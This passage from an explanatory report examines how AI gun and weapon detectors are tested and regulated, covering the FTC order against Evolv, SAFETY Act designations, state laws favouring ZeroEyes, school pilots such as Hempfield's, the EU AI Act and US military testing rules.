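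No test will include every coat, corridor and kind of gun. A supplier can respond by stating the operating conditions for which it claims the system works. For a gun detector, a short invented version might look like this:

| Condition | Stated limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Gun at least 50 pixels long | 59 walks at the greatest allowed distance |
| Light | No darker than the corridor with night lighting | 59 walks under night lighting |
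| Weapon | Pistols and rifles held in view | Six replicas, none of them in the training images |
| Camera | Three listed models, mounted 2.5 to 4 metres high | Walks past each model at both heights |
| Software | One model version and threshold | Record of the version tested |

The FIDO Alliance's scheme requires a document of this kind, describing the environment and the ways a manufacturer may build the sensor into a product. If the supplier allows a protective cover over a camera, for example, the laboratory has to make sure that the cover does no harm. It may do so by reasoning, but must run a test if reasoning does not settle it.

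A safety case goes further and sets out the whole argument in writing, from the main claim down to the evidence and assumptions behind it. The claim might be that the system detects at least 95% of visible guns on covered cameras. One easily accepted assumption would be that a detector that works at 2.5 and 4 metres also works at 3 metres. A much more doubtful one might be that real attackers hold guns roughly as the volunteers did. Writing these assumptions down lets readers see how much the claim depends on the doubtful one.

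For Antioch High School, such a document would have had to list which parts of the cafeteria the detection covered. The school would then have known which parts were not covered, though the document could not have made them safer.

An attack may happen outside the conditions stated for a detector. Suppose 80% of gun incidents at a school would fall within those conditions, where testing has shown a miss rate below 1%. The miss rate in the other 20% is unknown and could be 100%, so the overall miss rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%. Ten times as many test walks within the stated conditions would lower that only to about 20.1%. It would fall to 10.9% if brighter lights or a better-placed camera brought half of the remaining incidents within the stated conditions.

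The 80% is itself a guess, because nobody can foresee every condition a detector will meet. The supplier can, however, add to the list of conditions after deployment. Each miss, false alarm or image-quality warning from a live site may reveal a condition missing from the list, and the safety case should then either exclude that condition or cite a new test of it.

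## Who tests these systems before use, and against what rules?

Suppliers usually test civilian systems themselves and decide what to test. The US has no official government benchmark for visual gun detection, according to *How AI Gun Detection Works* (2026) by ROC, which sells a gun detector. ROC advertises its high rankings in the government's public tests of face and fingerprint recognition, but it has no equivalent ranking for gun detection. It advises buyers to try any product on their own cameras, including in poor light and at a distance.

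US agencies do get involved, but mostly after a product is on sale, or to judge something other than its accuracy.

### The FTC's case against Evolv

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising but does not approve products before sale. In 2024 it brought a case about Express, a walk-through scanner that Evolv had placed in more than 800 schools.

Evolv advertised that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, work faster and more accurately than a metal detector, and cut labour costs by 70%. The FTC alleged that these claims were false or misleading. In October 2022, for example, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. School officials responded by raising the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to find more knives,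 but said it would still miss some and raise more false alarms.

The complaint also disputed Evolv's claim that Express was a "weapons detection" system and not a metal detector. According to a passage quoted by the EFF, a digital rights group, the FTC considered this purely a marketing distinction because the scanners detect only metal.

A separate charge concerned a test report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. Evolv had advertised the report as validation by a fully independent third party. The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at its conferences (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Buyers of camera systems also receive "third-party" reports, and could ask who designed the test and whether the supplier could change the text.

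Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a federal court approved the order on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The rule covers every Evolv product, and the FTC may pose as a customer to check compliance.

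The order sets no minimum detection rate or number of trials. It also applies only when Evolv makes a claim, so the company could sell a scanner without evidence of its accuracy if it gave no accuracy figures. The order does not bind other suppliers, although the general law against deceptive advertising applies to them too.

Some schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel within 60 days of being notified. The order excluded districts that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. The FTC presumably thought these districts were better able to judge the product for themselves. Schools that cancelled owed nothing for later years but got no refund for earlier ones.

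All five commissioners voted for the case, but Holyoak (2024) opposed the right to cancel.

Evolv said the FTC had challenged only its past marketing, not the "core efficacy" of its products, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The order lets Evolv keep selling the same scanners. But the complaint, as Ferguson describes it, alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether that was true.

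### What a SAFETY Act designation examines

Gun-detection suppliers often advertise a designation under the SAFETY Act, a US law from 2002. Congress passed it so that companies could sell anti-terrorism products without fearing ruinous lawsuits after an attack. If victims of a terrorist attack sue the seller of a designated product, the seller's liability is limited to the amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) requires, and the seller cannot owe punitive damages. According to DHS, a designation typically lasts five years and can be renewed.

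DHS reviews documents and does not accept samples of the technology. The seller answers questions about how well the technology works and supplies its own test data. Experts from government, national laboratories and universities assess the application. A decision usually takes 90 days from the start of the review, according to the programme's FAQ, which also states that a designation is not an endorsement. The programme's office has not adopted any standards for judging the technology.

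The law's criteria, listed in OpenJurist's *6 USC 441*, include "prior United States Government use or demonstrated substantial utility and effectiveness" but set no minimum recall or limit on false alarms.

The evidence DHS expects depends on the level of approval. According to its guidance for applicants, the seller of a technology that nobody has tested or used in practice should apply for a developmental designation, which usually lasts three years. If the technology has some history of use, the seller should apply for a full designation. A technology with substantial use may qualify for certification, which gives the seller a further legal defence.

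Suppliers make the designation sound more like a product test. ZeroEyes (2024) calls it "the best validation metric in the industry" and says it involves constant re-certification. Omnilert (2025) says DHS gives this recognition only to effective products.

The designation does have some value as evidence. ZeroEyes had to show a record of successful deployment and thorough testing to get its own, according to Security Systems News' *ZeroEyes achieves full SAFETY Act Designation*. Outside experts have therefore seen data that schools have not. But those experts depended on what the company gave them, and a school cannot learn from the designation how many guns the system missed or in what light. ZeroEyes also had help from a former deputy project leader of the DHS programme, now a consultant. This suggests that a good application takes specialist knowledge, and is no sign of anything improper.

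The legal protection concerns terrorist attacks, so it would probably not apply to a lawsuit over a false alarm like the one at Kenwood High School.

ZeroEyes was the first gun-detection supplier to get a designation, and others have followed. Omnilert announced a full designation in March 2025, and DHS's *Approved Technologies* lists IntelliSee's firearm detection from November 2025. ROC's platform received a developmental designation in July 2026, according to DHS's *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations*, two months after ROC had called AI gun detection "production-grade". DHS also approved an X-ray bag scanner from Evolv, a different product from Express, in May 2026, about 18 months after the court order on Evolv's advertising claims.

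### State laws that favoured one supplier

Several US states have paid for gun detection on terms that only one company could meet. In 2024, the Kansas legislature passed a budget with up to $5 million in grants for gun detection software in schools. The software had to be patented, hold a SAFETY Act designation, be in use in at least 30 states, and recognise three broad classes of firearm with at least 300 subclasses and 2,000 "permutations". Lieb and Hanna (2024) reported in *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states* that only ZeroEyes met all the criteria, and that the company had promoted them to the lawmakers.

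None of these criteria measures how well the detector works. The number of states reflects sales, and a patent shows that an invention is new. A detector with 300 subclasses of firearm could still miss most pistols in a dim corridor.

Lieb and Hanna found that ZeroEyes also appeared to be the only company eligible under laws in Michigan and Utah and under bills in several other states. Campus Security Today's *Utah State Legislature Funds Gun Detection Technology and Incident Management System* (2024) describes the resulting contract to cover all public schools in Utah.

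Kansas representative Kristey Williams said the state could not wait for normal bidding when students' safety was at stake, and that ZeroEyes' technology was unique. Company co-founder Sam Alaimo denied paying legislators to write ZeroEyes into their bills and said legislators who did so were choosing vetted technology. The Kansas committee had seen a live demonstration and photographs of guns the system had found, neither of which could show how many guns it had missed.

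Omnilert, one of the critics, had an obvious commercial interest, since it was already in hundreds of schools but had no patent or designation at the time. Its marketing chief told the Salina Post (2024) that requiring the designation was a way to shut out competitors. Jason Stoddard, who runs school safety for a Maryland district, had a different objection. He called the technology "absolutely wonderful" but said that 95% of US schools probably had more urgent needs, such as door locks and staff.

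Kansas governor Laura Kelly kept the $5 million but vetoed the specific wording because it would have turned the grants into a "no-bid contract", according to Insurance Journal (2024).

Several suppliers now hold designations, so requiring one no longer singles out ZeroEyes. But a state still cannot tell from a designation which product is more accurate. A legislature could instead require every bidder to take the same staged test and publish its misses and false alarms.

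### Published tests of visual gun detection

Very few independent tests of commercial gun detectors are public. Academic benchmarks such as *CCTV-Gun* compare research models, and a supplier's model may perform better or worse than those.

A California school district, Escondido Union, published one of the rare product tests. In August 2022, police officers walked past six of its cameras with rifles and handguns while Omnilert's software was running. These are the results from EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022*:

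| Camera | Detections | The tester's comments |
|---|---|---|
| School car park, camera 1 | 0 | Missed a handgun held up well within the advertised range |
| School car park, camera 2 | 2 | An officer walked around with a rifle for a long time |
| School lobby | Several | None at the public entrance, which is far from the camera |
| District office entrance | 3 | An older camera, with slow alerts |
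| District office lobby | 7 | Expected many more |
| Gate intercom | 1 | A low-resolution unit planned for all sites |

The district had good access because it used the real product on its own cameras and could compare the alerts with the recordings. It also found problems it would not have found by testing on stored images. The lobby camera was in the wrong place for the entrance, and the tester wondered whether the car park camera was drawing its own boxes on the video and confusing the detector.

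The test does not give a miss rate, because nobody counted how many times a gun came into view. It also took place on a single morning and did not measure false alarms. Several detections during one walk may be enough to raise the alarm, so "fewer than expected" is not always a failure, though the car park camera that detected nothing clearly failed. Omnilert has had four years to improve its software, but nobody has published a comparable test of a recent version.

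Philadelphia's transit agency, SEPTA, ran a longer trial of ZeroEyes on 300 cameras. It ended the trial after ten months, and a spokesman said the system had alerted police to someone with a gun only a few times, according to KYW Newsradio. Alaimo blamed SEPTA's cameras, which he described to 6abc as "archaic".

That explanation is plausible, since some of the cameras were analogue. But ZeroEyes promises to work with the cameras a customer already has, so it could have checked their pictures before the trial began. As with the entrance scanners in Baltimore City, the low number of alerts could mean either few guns or many misses. Having someone walk past the cameras with a replica gun a few times at the start would have helped show which.

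### The Hempfield pilot

A pilot test can serve its purpose by stopping a launch, as one did in 2026 at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania. The system tested there uses Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras.

The system, Wi-AI, comes from CurvePoint, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Sensors near the entrance measure how people and the things they carry disturb radio waves, and software looks for patterns that suggest a weapon. The system could in principle find a gun inside a bag, which a camera cannot. Reese (2025) reports in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* that Hempfield joined a group of 15 districts that CurvePoint expected to take part in its pilot.

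CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* reports that installation began in December 2025 and that the school planned to introduce the system in late September 2026. The school hoped it would reach 95% accuracy and become the main detector, but it repeatedly flagged binders, metal water bottles and battery packs as weapons. "It's not near 95%," the superintendent said, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school switched it off, kept its existing walk-through detector and will get its money back.

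Hempfield had set a target in advance and had not yet removed the old detector, so it could stop without leaving the entrance unprotected. Because of the refund, it also had no financial reason to accept a poor result.

The 95% accuracy target was vague, because a single figure shows little when hardly any students carry weapons. A system that met it could still have raised about 50 false alarms for every 1,000 unarmed people who came in. A better target would have set separate limits for misses and false alarms. Neither the school nor CurvePoint has published either rate.

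CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield was a test site and that the company was not currently supporting any operational deployments. In March, however, CurvePoint (2026) had announced a "new deployment agreement" for four doors at another Pennsylvania high school and stated that Wi-AI "provides real-time threat detection". Parents reading that announcement would not have known that the product was still in testing.

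### When the EU AI Act would require testing

The European Union's AI Act can require testing before sale, but it probably does not cover most gun detectors. Its main testing duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components of products that already need an outside safety check, such as lifts, and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III.

Gun detection is not on that list, so the answer depends on what else the system does:

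| System | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects guns in a school corridor and alerts a guard | Probably not. The education entry covers admissions, grading and cheating in exams |
| Sends police to the scene automatically | Possibly. The list includes systems used to dispatch emergency services |
| Also identifies the person by their face | Generally yes, as remote biometric identification |
| Detects drones near a power station | Possibly, as a safety component of critical infrastructure |

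A supplier could therefore move its product into the high-risk group by adding a feature. ROC, for example, offers gun detection alongside face recognition and watchlists. The Act bans police use of live face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions.

Suppliers must test a high-risk system before selling it, against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. Their data must represent the places and people the system is meant for, as far as possible. They must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for users, and design the system so that people can oversee it and are aware of automation bias. These duties address several problems from earlier sections, such as a detector trained on one kind of camera and sold for another.

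But the Act sets no limit on how many guns a detector may miss. For most of the listed uses, the supplier assesses its own compliance, and an outside body is involved only in some cases, mainly for biometric systems. After a substantial modification, the supplier has to repeat the assessment, unless it planned the change and documented it in the original assessment.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for safety components in products, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems on the market before the relevant date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must eventually comply.

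The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same drone detector to an army and a power company, the Act can apply to the power company's version but not the army's.

### How the US military tests

The main US rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. A vision model that only points out vehicles to an analyst is not an autonomous weapon under this definition, even if the analyst's decision leads to an attack.

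For weapons it covers, the directive requires tests of both hardware and software. The tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and try to counter it. After later changes, testers must check that the safety features still work. Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review when there is an urgent military need.

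The directive sets no maximum error rate. The officials who review a weapon decide whether it has passed, and they may accept different risks for a system that shoots down missiles than for one that attacks vehicles near civilians.

The armed services' test organisations carry out most operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the equipment in conditions meant to resemble combat. For major programmes, US law generally bars the manufacturer's employees from helping to run these tests, which is a stricter limit on suppliers than any civilian rule described above. A vision model bought as software may not count as a major programme, so it may be exempt.

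A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees tests of important programmes and reports on them to Congress. In December 2024, it issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). He argued that this would remove duplicated work and save money. The services still run their own operational tests, but the cut left about half as many people to check whether those tests were realistic while the armed forces were buying more AI.

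The Pentagon has also published some of its methods for testing image-recognition models. Its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability programme offers free software for this. One tool, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, alters test images to imitate effects such as haze, blur or a different sensor, so testers can see where a detector's accuracy collapses. Another, DataEval, looks for duplicate images and for differences between the training data and the images a model processes in use.

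A school's supplier could use the same tools. These tools test the model but not the reviewers or the radio link. Altered images are also simulations, so they have the limits described in the previous section.

### The rules side by side

The table shows what each set of rules requires, which may be less than a careful supplier does.

| | FTC order on Evolv | SAFETY Act designation | School's own pilot | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US autonomous weapons |
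|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Evolv or testers it chooses | The seller, and DHS reviews the evidence | The school, often with the supplier | Usually the supplier | Mostly the armed services |
| On which data? | Any that experts would accept | The seller's choice | The school's own cameras or entrances | Data that represent the intended use | Trials in realistic conditions |
| On the final device? | Not specified | DHS does not test it | Yes | The finished system, but not every site's hardware | Yes |
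| With human reviewers? | Not specified | Not specified | Only if the school includes them | Human oversight is required, but no set test of reviewers | With the troops who will operate it |
| Are results public? | No, but the FTC can demand records | No | Rarely | Users get accuracy figures, not the full results | Some summaries |
| Are updates retested? | New claims need evidence that still holds | Only significant changes need a new review | Only if the school repeats the test | After substantial modifications | Yes, for safety features |

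A school's own pilot comes closest to testing what the school will use. But one school can rarely stage the hundreds of independent trials needed to show a low miss rate, and few schools publish what they find. The military tests whole systems with their operators, but outsiders see little of the results.

### Should suppliers publish their results?

Suppliers' strongest argument for secrecy is that attackers could use a published list of weaknesses, such as the distances and lighting in which a detector fails. Evolv has made this argument about its scanners, and it objected when IPVM, a trade publication that tests security equipment, reported on them. One weakness it asked IPVM not to report was that the scanners mistook some Chromebooks for weapons, according to IPVM's *Evolv And PatriotOne Compete As NCS4 Says "Transparency Is a Priority"*.

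That information would have helped a school, because its students carry Chromebooks every day and staff would have to search their bags. It seems unlikely to help an attacker. False alarm figures in general reveal little that is useful for an attack, so security is not a good reason to keep them secret.

Information about misses is more sensitive, but a supplier could still publish its overall miss rate and the number of trials, and give the breakdown by distance and light only to customers. Customers need that breakdown to place their cameras, as the shooting at Antioch High School showed.

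Suppliers also have commercial reasons not to publish test results. The results can reveal how a product works, and a company that publishes its real miss rate may lose sales to one that advertises 99% accuracy without publishing any results. A shared test would reduce the risk of losing sales this way, because every supplier's figures would appear together.

In response to critics, Evolv says it has always encouraged customers to test products independently and talk to other users. Both are sensible, but other users may not know how accurate their system is. According to an IPVM headline, a Maryland school customer was satisfied with Evolv despite a false alarm ratio of 250 to 1. A customer could be just as satisfied with a detector that misses guns if nobody had brought one through it. Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Undark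 that there is "a real mismatch" between what people expect of these technologies and what they can do.

Armed forces have a better case for secrecy, since their opponents look for conditions in which a detector fails. But the troops who rely on the detector also need to know those conditions. The public learned of Maven's poor results in snow from journalists, and a commander in a snowy region would have needed to know about them well before that.
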